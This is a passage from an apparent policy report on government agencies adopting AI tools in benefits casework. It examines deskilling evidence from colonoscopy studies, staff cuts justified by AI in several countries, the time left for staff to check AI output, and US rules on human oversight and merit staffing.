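**Experienced staff leave.** Suppose an agency has always lost and replaced 12% of its caseworkers each year, and everyone is equally likely to leave. Only about 4% of its staff ($0.88^{25}$) would have at least 25 years of service, the standard the Californian processor had in mind. That is about 41 people in a workforce of 1,000. If all 41 took an early-retirement offer, the headcount would fall by only 4%, and hiring 41 recruits would restore it.

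**Caseworkers who stay practise less.** A caseworker who reads AI summaries for three years may lose the habit of searching a long file for a fact nobody has pointed out. Personnel records won't show this because her title and years of service are unaffected, and she may not notice it herself because she still remembers how the work went. In a trial with software engineers that Magesh and colleagues cite, AI help led participants to write more security flaws into their code and made them more confident that it had none.

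**Recruits never do the task unaided.** This loss grows with ordinary turnover, even if nobody's skill fades. If an agency of $N$ caseworkers loses a share $q$ each year and trains all replacements only with the tool, the number who have ever worked without it after $t$ years is

$$U_t = N(1-q)^t$$

If an agency starts with 1,000 caseworkers and 12% of those remaining leave each year, 880 are left after one year and 528 after five. The 12% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

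| Share leaving each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 774 | 599 |
| 12% | 880 | 528 | 279 |
| 20% | 800 | 328 | 107 |
| 42% | 580 | 66 | 4 |

The last row is close to the rate at which the Home Office was losing asylum caseworkers in 2024 and 2025. It probably overstates the loss there, because those leavers had typically stayed only about 11 months. The number of older staff falls more slowly than the formula predicts if most leavers are recent recruits, and faster if most are retiring.

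Having once worked without the tool is also a lenient test of skill, because the 528 would include someone who did so for only a month before the launch. But the other 472, who learned with the tool, can presumably decide some simple claims by hand.

The shortage affects reviewers later than caseworkers. If the agency promotes only people with at least three years' service to quality assurance, 77% of eligible staff in year five would have worked without the tool, but only 41% in year ten. The agency might see no problem for the first five years and then struggle to find people who can check the tool's work from their own experience.

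A fairly small change in training limits the loss. If a share $s$ of recruits first learns to decide claims by hand, the number becomes

$$U_t = N\left[(1-q)^t + s\left(1-(1-q)^t\right)\right]$$

With a quarter of recruits, or 30 people a year, the agency would have about 646 such caseworkers after five years instead of 528. In the long run the number would settle at 250 instead of falling towards zero.

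### What happened when doctors worked without AI again

The model counts people and doesn't show how quickly skill fades. Some measurements of this come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere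 between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. The review notes that the season, a change in the mix of patients or a trend already under way could also explain the fall. It calls the result an early signal, and it found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after they had stopped. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies in their careers and six had done more. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger, with the number of examinations in brackets.

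| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% (678) | 39.5% (651) | 36.3% (476) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (1,075) | 26.7% (1,088) | 27.2% (1,045) |

Only the less experienced doctors found more with the AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last. The 36.3% detection rate in the final phase mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations, rather than a partly lasting gain. Three of the seven, all with low detection rates at the start, contributed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies to that phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's detection rate would have been 35.8%. After adjusting for differences between doctors and patients, they found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

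The Norwegian trial found no significant change, but that does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%, against 28.3% at the start. A fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also counted polyps by the doctor's estimate of their size, without laboratory confirmation, so it would not have shown a decline in finding smaller adenomas. Like the Polish study, it had no group of doctors who never used AI. The less experienced doctors had on average about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, and normal improvement over that time could have hidden some loss.

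Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the software was on. Doctors who rely on the software's marks may search less actively, and may return to searching properly once the marks are gone for good. If so, the Polish result reflects a reversible habit. The explanation is reasonable, but neither study tested it, and the trials also differed in country, patients and measure.

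Even a reversible habit matters for an agency, because its staff would normally use the tool every day and work without it only for certain cases or during an outage. This resembles the Polish situation more than the Norwegian one.

### How far colonoscopy resembles casework

VA's evidence tool is the casework system most like the polyp software. Both point to things and leave the person to decide, and the danger is that the person stops looking where the tool has not pointed. An asylum summary may take away much more practice. A doctor with AI still guides the camera through the whole bowel, but a caseworker who relies on a summary may not read the transcript at all. However, reading may be a more durable skill than spotting a shape on a moving picture. Doctors also learn from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, while a caseworker may never hear that she missed a fact.

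The Colorado trial came close to testing this in a benefits office, because its eight adjudicators switched between working with and without the tool every week. Comparing their early and late unaided questionnaires might have shown whether their own questions got better or worse. Magesh and colleagues compared the two conditions overall and within two groups of adjudicators, but did not publish how the unaided work changed over the weeks. The switching could also have affected their overall result. If adjudicators learned good questions from the tool and reused them in weeks without it, their unaided questionnaires would have improved, and the trial would have understated the tool's benefit. If they became careless instead, the trial would have overstated the benefit.

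Any agency that already uses an AI tool could repeat the Polish comparison with its own staff if it has a sample of cases they decided by hand before the launch. It would ask the same people to decide similar cases without the tool a year later, and have reviewers mark both sets without knowing which was which. Comparing the results with those of staff who had not yet received the tool would show how much of any change came from new rules or harder claims.

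### The case that AI builds skill

Supporters of these tools can reply that the old way of learning was slow, patchy and unfair to claimants. A private question bank helps only its owner and disappears when she leaves. Magesh and colleagues trained the Colorado model on experienced adjudicators' questions, which a larger model had first edited for grammar and precision. A recruit with this tool sees good questions from the first day instead of starting with an empty spreadsheet.

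The tool may also make decisions more consistent. Whether someone qualifies for benefits should not depend on which official opens the claim, and in the trial the gap between two weaker adjudicators and their colleagues closed when they had the tool. Adjudicators followed up on 87% of claims with or without the tool, so it did not lead them to send needless questions.

None of this yet shows that anyone learned. All eight participants were fairly experienced, and Magesh and colleagues left testing new recruits to future work. The two adjudicators improved while they had the tool, as did the less experienced Norwegian doctors, but the doctors showed no clear gain once the tool was removed. Better performance may be enough for an agency that always has the tool, but if the agency needs people to check it, recruits have to be able to see what the tool has left out.

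Greater consistency can make mistakes harder to find. When adjudicators overlook different things, reviewers who compare their work will see disagreements and ask who is right. If eight adjudicators all follow the same suggestions, they will tend to overlook the same things, and comparing their work won't reveal what they missed. The tool also reflects only what experts knew when they handled the claims it was trained on, which in Colorado were filed since January 2022. When the law changes, somebody has to write the questions that no old claim contains.

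The argument for AI is strongest in offices where caseworkers were not developing expertise anyway. If they typically leave within a year, the realistic comparison for a recruit who uses an AI tool is a recruit without one, not a 25-year veteran. The tool cannot erode skill that such an office never built, but it may give managers a reason to stop trying to keep people longer.

Pahlka told WhoWhatWhy that legislatures, agencies and courts keep adding requirements and almost never remove any, and that new AI tools could help cut them back if politicians were willing. With shorter rules, recruits would need less time to become competent checkers, and the agency would lose less each time a checker left.

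### Practice without the tool

Bainbridge's remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that is impossible, to give them practice on a simulator. Even a simple simulator can teach the basics. Besides learning to recognise known faults, people need practice in solving problems that the instructions don't cover.

Agencies keep thousands of closed claims, which could serve as a cheap simulator for training. A recruit could read an old claim, write her own questions and then compare them with the tool's draft and with what an expert asked. This would give her the practice and feedback that Bainbridge thinks knowledge requires, without delaying a real claimant. Using closed claims also avoids a drawback of planted errors. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting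 the system.

Engstrom and Ho propose reserving some live cases for manual decisions to measure error rates, which would also give caseworkers some practice. But 3,500 manual cases spread over 1,000 caseworkers is only three or four each a year. If every caseworker decided one claim in ten by hand, each would do about 50 a year. If the tool cuts the time per claim by 20%, handling a tenth of the claims without it would raise total staff time by 2.5%, a modest increase.

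Managers may find even this hard to defend when the tool works well, because money budgeted for training will look like preparation for something that almost never happens. But Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

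## Staff cuts and the savings expected from AI

Time for training is hard to protect when the staff budget is shrinking. Several governments announced large cuts to their workforces in 2025 and 2026, and ministers often mentioned AI in the same speech. These announcements can merge three different situations:

- A government cuts posts because it expects AI to do the work.
- A government cuts posts for another reason, usually to save money, and then relies on AI to fill the gap.
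- An agency moves staff to other work after a tool has taken over part of their job.

How an agency reduces its casework staff affects whether anyone has time to check the AI tool. If it cuts posts because of a measured saving, it knows how long the remaining work takes, including checks. If it cuts posts to meet a budget, it loses staff time before it knows how much the tool will save. If it moves staff to other jobs, people who know the rules stay in the agency, at least for a few years.

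### Cuts that ministers justify with AI

The Dutch government announced on 26 October 2026 that it would cut about 25,000 of its roughly 160,000 civil servants. It wants to save €900 million a year by 2027 and €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). Eric van den Burg, the state secretary in charge, promised a government that is "simpler, smarter, and smaller". He said fewer people could run it because ministers plan to scrap 500 rules a year, which would leave less work, and because new technology would reduce the need for staff and outside contractors. He also cited motions in which parliament had called for a 20% rise in productivity through AI.

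The 20% staff cut is a political demand rather than a measured result. The cabinet set it before saying which tasks AI would take over, and will present its plans for using AI only in early 2027. Police and defence are among the exempt areas. The largest reductions fall on ministries, inspectorates and the implementing agencies, which apply policy to individual people and companies. Van den Burg told parliament that some departments could shrink by 45% or even 60%.

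New Zealand's finance minister, Nicola Willis, had announced a similar plan in May to cut about 8,700 public service jobs, or 14%, by mid-2029, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs* (2026). Willis presented the cuts as a response to AI tools that would "deliver better value for money", 1News' *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced* (2026) reports. She complained of a "dangerously slow take up" of digital technology and AI in Otago Daily Times' *$2.4 billion in savings as thousands of public service jobs cut* (2026). She also planned to merge departments and cut most agencies' budgets three years in a row, Newsday reported.

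The size of the cut seems to come from a population ratio instead. Willis said that public servants had historically made up about 1% of the population, which in a country of just over five million people is close to her target of 55,000 staff. The Public Service Association (PSA), a trade union, calls the 1% target arbitrary in its press statement *Poll* (2026). In a survey the union commissioned, 53% of New Zealanders rejected the plan to replace some of the workers with AI. The union released the results on the day it launched an election campaign against the government, and the survey measures what people believe, not what the tools can do. The union's other objection, that no country has yet replaced public sector workers with AI on this scale, is harder to dismiss. The Dutch plan is larger, but it came four months later and still has no AI programme attached.

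New Zealand's planned cuts could become smaller or deeper after the election of 7 November 2026. Willis lost her seat. The final count left the right-wing parties with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, so they need the support of a new centrist party, according to Associated Press' *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026). ACT, one of these right-wing parties, wants steep spending cuts and no longer accepts that the prime minister's party should hold the finance ministry, according to *Voters desert New Zealand’s main parties* (2026).

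### The UK's target for administration budgets

In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, told UK government departments to cut their administration budgets by 15% by the end of the decade. She mentioned around 10,000 job losses when interviewers pressed her, but the Institute for Government, a think tank, stresses that this was not a target. It approved of her decision not to set a headcount target, because earlier governments had missed theirs and distorted departments' work in trying to meet them. Other experts warned her not to justify the cuts with "overinflated claims" about AI, according to Big Issue's *Don't justify spending cuts with 'overinflated' promises on AI, Labour told*.

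In June 2025 the spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, raised the overall cut to 16% by 2029-30. Markson (2026), in *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates*, quotes the official aim of moving money "towards the services that the public rely on". DWP and the Home Office agreed to cut 15%, and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), 17%. The UK set its target for reasons other than AI, which is one of several means of meeting it.

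Because staff account for about four-fifths of administration spending, the number of administrative staff would have to fall by 18%, according to an estimate in Civil Service World's *Promising to do more with less has obvious attractions*. The Institute for Government puts the reduction at between 29,000 and 40,000 jobs. Its figures imply that administration budgets pay for about 160,000 to 220,000 people, less than half of the civil service, which employs more than 500,000. The Cabinet Office describes the target as a cut in "back office costs", so many caseworkers probably fall outside it. But it may well cover the people who write guidance, train caseworkers or test software, and a department that loses them could lose its ability to check a tool even if it keeps all its caseworkers.

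*Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) sets out the savings the government expects from each department, which total almost £14 billion a year by 2028-29.

| Department | Total saving a year by 2028-29 | Budget line that includes AI | What AI is meant to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC | £773 million | £235 million, modern IT systems | Make internal work more efficient |
| Home Office | £533 million | £380 million, structure and workforce | Free staff from manual processes |
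| DWP | £312 million | £177 million, digital services | Streamline benefit administration and cut paperwork |
| Treasury | £13 million | £6 million, AI and automation | Draft replies to letters, speed up sanctions casework |

Only the Treasury gives AI and automation a line of their own, and it is by far the smallest in the table. The Treasury also admits most plainly that AI will replace posts, as it expects "central resources to be scaled back" once software allocates correspondence and drafts the replies. The Home Office, by contrast, says that staff will have more time for "more complex tasks" and that it will limit recruitment without harming its operations. Neither the Home Office nor DWP says how many caseworkers it expects to do without.

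The plans also go further than the evidence supports. The Home Office's evaluation of its asylum tools did not establish whether they save money. The Department for Business and Trade counted on AI tools to help shrink its support functions, although its own Copilot evaluation found no robust evidence of higher productivity. By July 2026 the department was going through what Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) calls an "AI-enabled" restructure and criticises as reform by stealth.

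The government added to the pressure in November 2025, when it asked departments for another £2.8 billion of efficiencies in 2028-29, rising to £4.9 billion by 2031. Helen Miller, director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, which analyses public spending, called the extra savings "quite a big deal" in Civil Service World's *Budget 2025* (2025). Markson reports that the Institute for Government complained of a "cart-before-the-horse approach" because the government had not said how it would find the £2.8 billion. It also calculated that the 8,583 voluntary departures planned by August 2025 would cover less than a third of even its lower estimate of job cuts. Unless managers can refuse applications, the best checkers could be the first to leave under a voluntary scheme.

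In July 2026 the National Audit Office asked for better workforce planning (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*, 2026). Two weeks later Andy Burnham, now prime minister, said that the civil service "must become smaller and more strategic" (Civil Service World, *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says*, 2026). In October his chancellor, John Healey, signalled that the 2027 spending review would bring more departmental cuts (LBC, *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts*). That month the largest civil service union, PCS, was preparing a strike ballot of its roughly 170,000 members. Its demands include an "end to damaging job-cut programmes" (Kaye, *The Re:View 16 October 2026*, 2026).

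The opposition Conservatives go further and promise to cut 132,000 posts. They based that figure on the size of the civil service in 2016, not on an estimate of what AI can do. Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant, made the official case for AI in November. Head Topics' *Cabinet Secretary Demands Civil Service Cut Back to 2016 Size* reports that she planned to call AI a "paradigm shift" that could overcome the limits of human bandwidth. Its headline wrongly attributes the Conservatives' demand to her.

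Headcount totals don't show whether a department has kept the staff who check its AI. The Cabinet Office paid 383 people to leave in 2025-26 and recruited 627, while its total staff fell by 22%, according to London Business News' *Labour told to 'come clean on the cost'*. It could now be better or worse at overseeing software, depending on whom it hired and lost.

### Social Security cut first and promised technology later

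The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, lost about 7,500 employees, or 13% of its staff, between January 2025 and January 2026 (Romig and O'Connor, *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, 2026). By June the loss had reached 8,000, or 14% (Rodriguez, *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025*, 2026). SSA has not had so few employees since 1967, when it served 52 million fewer people. Romig and O'Connor work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the cuts, but their staffing figures come from the federal personnel office.

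More than half of the first 7,500 staff losses were in three types of job. Nearly 1,800 were social insurance specialists, who help people apply and process their applications. About 1,300 were contact representatives, who deal with visitors and callers. More than 1,100 were IT workers, who would have to build or maintain any technology meant to replace the others.

Romig and O'Connor write that the administration never fully explained why it wanted the cuts. SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, wants a "digital first" agency and has promised that greater efficiency will make up for part of the lost staff. The agency denies that its service has suffered. But as of March 2026, Bisignano had not explained how the agency would become more efficient, and its performance plan for the year listed "TBD" for many of its main customer service targets. Leaked documents showed that SSA aimed to halve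 the number of people served in its local offices in 2026. It cut staff before it had technology to replace them, and nobody outside the agency can say which tasks it expects AI to do.

To fill the gaps, SSA reassigned 1,000 field office employees to its national phone line starting in July 2025, which increased the number of agents there by 25%. It later added staff from across the agency. Many of the reassigned staff had never served the public and may not have known the benefit rules, yet they received only a few hours of training before taking calls. A new claims representative or disability examiner typically needs two years to learn to handle a large and varied workload.

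Phone waits fell, but SSA's preferred measure exaggerates the improvement. The "average speed of answer" was 11 minutes in January 2026, but about three-quarters of callers who want an agent ask for a call back, and SSA counts their wait as zero. If the other quarter averaged 44 minutes on hold, the measure would still be 11 minutes. SSA's inspector general found that average total waits in 2025 ranged from 45 minutes to two hours. Local offices also had more than 12 million unprocessed transactions, such as claims and address changes, in December 2025, according to the Washington Post.

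The losses will affect checking for years, because SSA also nearly stopped hiring. It hired fewer than 100 people in 2025, less than 2% of its average annual intake. Of its roughly 50,000 employees at the start of 2026, fewer than 850 had under two years of federal service and fewer than 7,800 had under five. So for now the workforce is unusually experienced, and at least 84% have five or more years of service. These employees could be good checkers if SSA kept them in jobs they know. But about 5,000 people leave in a typical year, and almost nobody is in training to replace them. SSA reportedly wants to add 1,000 employees in 2026, including at least 700 in customer service, but in March it was publicly recruiting for only eight roles, all in IT.

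### Staff moved to other work

Britain's Treasury said in an October 2026 press release, carried by Wired-Gov as *£16 billion productivity boost delivers better value and better services for taxpayers*, that HMRC's digital assistant had helped to handle 6.3 million interactions in 2024-25 and freed about 400 staff for more complex work. The claim is modest and fairly plausible, since simple questions take up a lot of call-handlers' time. The Treasury doesn't say what the more complex work is. If some of the 400 review the assistant's answers, HMRC is using part of the saved staff time for checking. The press release also reported £16 billion of efficiencies and savings across government in 2025-26. A Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times, *Can AI replace government jobs?*, notes that the announcement gives no figure for AI's share.

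Hong Kong's government is both moving staff and cutting posts. Its civil service secretary, Ingrid Yeung, said in September 2026 that 30 AI projects would save staff time and that the affected staff would move to other posts. The government also plans to cut 2% of its posts in each of two financial years, about 10,000 in all. *楊何蓓茵：公務員非鐵飯碗*, a report in the local newspaper am730, quotes her as saying that this involves no layoffs, only deleted vacancies and transfers. Current staff keep their jobs, but the government will have fewer people to call on when they retire.

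The French government said in June 2026 that it would give all public sector workers a conversational AI assistant, but would not accept AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises dealings with the public. This commitment protects posts, but it does not guarantee that staff will use the time saved to check the assistant's output.

### What a cut does to the time for checking

Suppose a tool reduces the time to handle a claim by a share $s$, before anyone checks its output. The agency then cuts its staff by a share $c$, and the number of claims grows by a share $g$. If each claim used to take $m$ minutes, the time left for checking is

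$$k = m\left(\frac{1-c}{1+g} - (1-s)\right)$$

If each caseworker works 1,600 hours a year, the imaginary agency with 1,000 caseworkers and 500,000 claims a year has 192 minutes for each claim. The next table is based on the assumption that a tool saves a fifth of that time. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours AI in government, estimated that AI could save this share of time in public sector work. Critics attacked its method because it relied on AI.

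| Change | Claims per caseworker | Minutes available per claim | Minutes left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 192 | 38 |
| 14% fewer staff | 581 | 165 | 12 |
| 14% fewer staff, 10% more claims | 640 | 150 | None (3 short) |
| 20% fewer staff | 625 | 154 | None |
| 45% fewer staff | 909 | 106 | None (48 short) |

SSA has lost 14% of its staff, and New Zealand planned to cut the same share. If an AI tool saves the promised 20% of handling time and the volume of claims stays the same, a 14% cut takes up more than two-thirds of the time that could have gone to checking, and a 20% cut takes up all of it. Some Dutch departments could face a 45% cut, which would require a tool that saves 45% of all handling time just to keep up with existing work, with no time left for checking. Trials of AI assistants in government offices give little reason to expect a saving that large across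 a whole job.

Agencies may also receive more requests because claimants can use AI too. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and his colleagues documented 84 cases in 11 countries of "agentic flooding", their term for a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests that people produce with AI. In most cases, people used chatbots to draft polished, legal-sounding text. Charging fees would quickly reduce the number of requests but could shut out people with genuine claims. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the Dutch bank ING, expects AI-written complaints to make the Dutch staff cuts harder to achieve, and notes that governments have hired again after earlier cuts.

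SSA's appeals show the effect of having fewer people to check decisions, even when AI isn't involved. Administrative law judges review the agency's refusals of disability benefits, and their number fell by 13% in the year to January 2026. From January 2025 to February 2026, the number of people waiting for a hearing rose by more than 73,000 to nearly 344,000, so pending cases per judge rose by more than 40%. SSA also lost hundreds of lawyers and paralegals, many of whom prepare hearings and draft decisions.

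Staff cuts do much less harm to measuring errors by sample. The 18 experts in the earlier example could still measure the imaginary agency's error rate after a 45% cut if they kept their jobs. An across-the-board cut of 14% would remove two or three of them. Exempting them would cost the agency almost nothing and preserve its best evidence about whether the other cuts did harm.

### The case for smaller workforces

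Some governments had grown quickly before the cuts. The Dutch central government's staff rose by 41% between 2018 and 2025, and Britain's civil service grew by more than a third in a decade. After losing 25,000 people, the Dutch government would still employ about a fifth more than in 2018. If the extra staff brought no matching improvement in decisions, a cut may do little damage. This argument doesn't apply to SSA, whose workforce had already shrunk by about 7,300 over the previous decade, and it is weak for a department that loses half its staff while the government as a whole loses 15%.

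The argument about backlogs is stronger, because a claimant who waits a year for a correct decision may go without rent money, and a faster process with slightly more errors could leave claimants better off overall. VA's average waiting time fell by half while the agency was losing claims processors, although overtime and earlier hiring helped. But to weigh speed against accuracy, an agency needs to know how many errors the faster process makes.

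Some posts would stay empty even without cuts. Germany expects more than a million public servants to retire by 2030, and the Home Office was losing over 40% of its asylum caseworkers a year. If an agency can't recruit, the realistic alternative to a caseworker using AI is a longer wait for claimants. Defenders of cuts should distinguish these posts from those an agency has chosen not to fill. SSA's hiring, for example, collapsed because the administration blocked recruitment. Deleting a vacant post doesn't immediately reduce an agency's capacity to handle cases manually, since nobody held the post, but it removes the money for training a successor.

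Tony Blair, the former prime minister who set up the institute, argued in the summer of 2026 that governments need "not civil-service retraining, but a new cadre of workforce". New recruits may well be better at building and running AI tools, but they would also need to know the benefit rules to judge whether a draft refusal is lawful. The people who could teach them those rules are often the staff whom governments are paying to leave.

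## What rules and published plans say about checkers

An agency can pay its most experienced caseworkers to leave and still comply with most rules on human oversight of AI. A rule may require that a person be present before an output takes effect, that this person be competent to check it, or that the agency keep enough competent people for its caseload. The UK, the US, the EU and Canada all call for a person to be present in at least some cases, and most of their rules also mention competence. None of the rules below sets a required number of staff.

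### Human control in UK guidance

The UK Government's AI Playbook says departments should have "meaningful human control at the right stages" and the skills they need to use AI. The Playbook is only guidance, and the Home Office says it did not follow the principles for its asylum tools. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* also calls for meaningful human review wherever AI could affect individuals. It says the people responsible for a service should be able to understand AI outputs, but they may be managers who never open a case file.

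A caseworker who follows DWP's rule to check AI output herself still can't hire a colleague when her caseload doubles.

Open Rights Group wrote in June 2026 that asylum caseworkers do not have to check AI outputs against the original source. The minister had told Parliament in April that they must read all the evidence specific to a claim. Both statements could be true, because a caseworker can read an interview transcript without comparing the AI summary with it. A published operating procedure could show whether the Home Office expects caseworkers to make that comparison, but Open Rights Group found none for either tool.

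### When a US agency must protect against errors

The White House budget office (OMB) issued the main US rules on agencies' own use of AI in April 2025, replacing a 2024 version. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" uses, in which AI is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal or similarly significant effect. For these uses, an agency must test the tool before launch, assess its impact and monitor it. It must also ensure "adequate human training and assessment", provide additional human oversight, offer a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. The rules do not set a required number of trained staff.

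The safeguards depend on how the agency classifies the tool. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA classified two similar uses differently. In its hospitals and clinics, VA is piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical note. VA treats this tool as high-impact and applies the safeguards. Staff can also paste clinical information into two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and ask for a note. VA did not classify these as high-impact, so the safeguards did not apply.

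The inspectors looked at 135 prompts (instructions to the AI) that staff had chosen to share in an internal application, and counted 79 as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. VA can't measure how often staff use the chat tools for clinical work, but the sample shows that staff were using general tools for the same job as the specialised one.

VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. VA's position has some basis in OMB's memorandum, which also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation". One leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which here means a doctor or nurse with a patient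 waiting.

The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes that found an invention rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. The researchers judged 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions to be major. That is about 0.7% for major inventions and 0.6% for major omissions, so a check that catches only invented statements would miss nearly half of the major errors. However, the study did not test VA's tools, and the two rates may have different denominators.

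VA had no way of learning its own error rates. It could not identify which records staff had written with AI. Its system for reporting safety incidents receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI. The system had no category for AI, so a manager would probably have filed such an incident under what happened to the patient. Many errors could therefore have occurred without any report mentioning AI.

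VA's claims processors use medical records as evidence, so they too may be relying on unmarked AI drafts.

VA accepted the inspectors' recommendations, one only in principle. It plans to complete the work by April 2027, which is 15 months after the inspectors first published their warning. VA intends to set rules for clinical use of the chat tools, with testing, training for specific uses and penalties for misuse.

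OMB's phrase "a principal basis" can let an agency avoid the training and oversight duties that would make its staff more likely to check AI output in casework. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. They stated that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions, and that they had confirmed the output against the source material. This is reasonable if they checked thoroughly. But an agency that merely assumes its staff check every summary can use the same argument to avoid those duties.

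### Merit staffing

US law regulated who may decide benefit claims long before AI. Under merit staffing, only civil servants hired through competitive, non-political rules may make certain benefit decisions. Ho and colleagues trace the requirement to the Social Security Act of 1935, which created federal-state partnerships for unemployment insurance and other programmes but left the choice of staff to the states. In 1936 only four states had applied civil service rules to their unemployment staff. Payments soon ran weeks late, and critics blamed officials who owed their jobs to politicians. President Roosevelt told Congress in January 1939 that "incompetent and politically dominated personnel" had done harm in some states, and later that year Congress required states to hire on merit.

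Federal merit staffing standards address competence by requiring states to select and promote people by ability, train and pay them fairly, and protect them from political pressure. They don't require states to hire enough people. During the pandemic, unemployment claims in some states reached 33 times the normal volume. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%.

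The requirement binds states that run certain federal programmes:

- **Unemployment insurance.** The original rule covered state personnel generally. The Labor Department later narrowed it to "inherently governmental" work, meaning work that only government employees should do.
- **SNAP food assistance.** Since 1977, states have had to use merit staff to certify applicants, which means deciding that a household qualifies. Only merit staff may hold the certification interview, with exceptions for disaster victims and some other households.
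- **Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes.** The federal agency that runs it has also declared that determining eligibility is inherently governmental.

The requirement does not cover VA's own benefits, so it did not stop VA from letting software grant survivors' claims.

The term "inherently governmental" comes from Circular A-76, a federal outsourcing policy that dates from 1966. Agencies must do inherently governmental work themselves and should generally buy commercial services from contractors. A 1983 version classed data processing as commercial. A state must therefore have its own staff decide a claim, but federal policy encourages it to buy the software from a company. This division was easier to apply when software only stored and printed decisions, because software that drafts a decision does part of the work reserved for staff.

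The Labor Department's guidance on unemployment claims is contradictory. In January 2021 the department reserved four tasks for merit staff: advising claimants on their eligibility, analysing facts to make a determination, making the determination, and supervising the people who do this work. It also prohibited automated decisions on fraud and overpayment. But in its 2012 handbook, the department accepts that some states issue certain decisions "without adjudicator intervention", as long as the facts "lead to only one conclusion".

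This rule is hard to apply to the warehouse worker's claim. If she states on a form that she is available for work, the handbook seems to let software accept her answer. An adjudicator must decide whether short staffing justified quitting, because that question has more than one possible answer. But the software has to tell the two questions apart. If it misses her remark about staffing, it may treat her case as an ordinary resignation with only one possible conclusion.

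The rules are even less clear about drafted questions. Ho and colleagues think tools that analyse cases for adjudicators could break the 2021 rule on analysing facts. Chatbots that tell claimants whether they qualify appear to break the rule on advice, although several states offer them. On a looser reading, a drafted question doesn't determine anything until an adjudicator sends it.

The SNAP rules have a similar gap. A study for the federal agency that oversees SNAP interpreted them to mean that a merit worker must "make the final decision on every case", though the regulation does not contain the words "final decision". Software could gather and arrange the information beforehand. If the study is right, a worker who approves a hundred prepared cases an hour would satisfy the requirement that a worker be involved, even if she never looked for errors.

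In January 2024 the same agency published guidance on advanced automation that relied on a duty to report major changes and hardly discussed merit staffing. A state must tell the agency if it substantially increases its reliance on automated systems for work that merit staff used to do, or if it reduces merit staff's responsibilities. A change that affects less than 5% of the state's SNAP applicants or participants generally doesn't count as major. This is the only rule here that directly addresses replacing caseworkers. It would let the federal government see when that happens, but it doesn't set a minimum number of staff.

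Deadlines put some pressure on states to hire. SNAP applicants should receive a decision within 30 days, and in 2023 twenty states met that deadline in less than 80% of cases. Alaska, which met it in 39% of cases, had 142 adjudicators and said it needed nearly 200 to clear its backlog. A state this short of staff can hire, miss the deadline, or automate and risk breaking the staffing rule. Ho and colleagues argue that many states chose to automate during the pandemic. Once a tool lets a state meet the deadline, that pressure to hire is gone.

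In 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to explain how states could use AI while complying with merit staffing requirements. The SNAP agency replied in April 2024 that all AI must comply with those requirements, without explaining how. President Trump has since revoked the order. The conflict between AI use and merit staffing was still unresolved as of the 2025 draft of Ho and colleagues' article, which proposes having merit staff evaluate the tools.

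### Overseers in the EU and contingency plans in Canada

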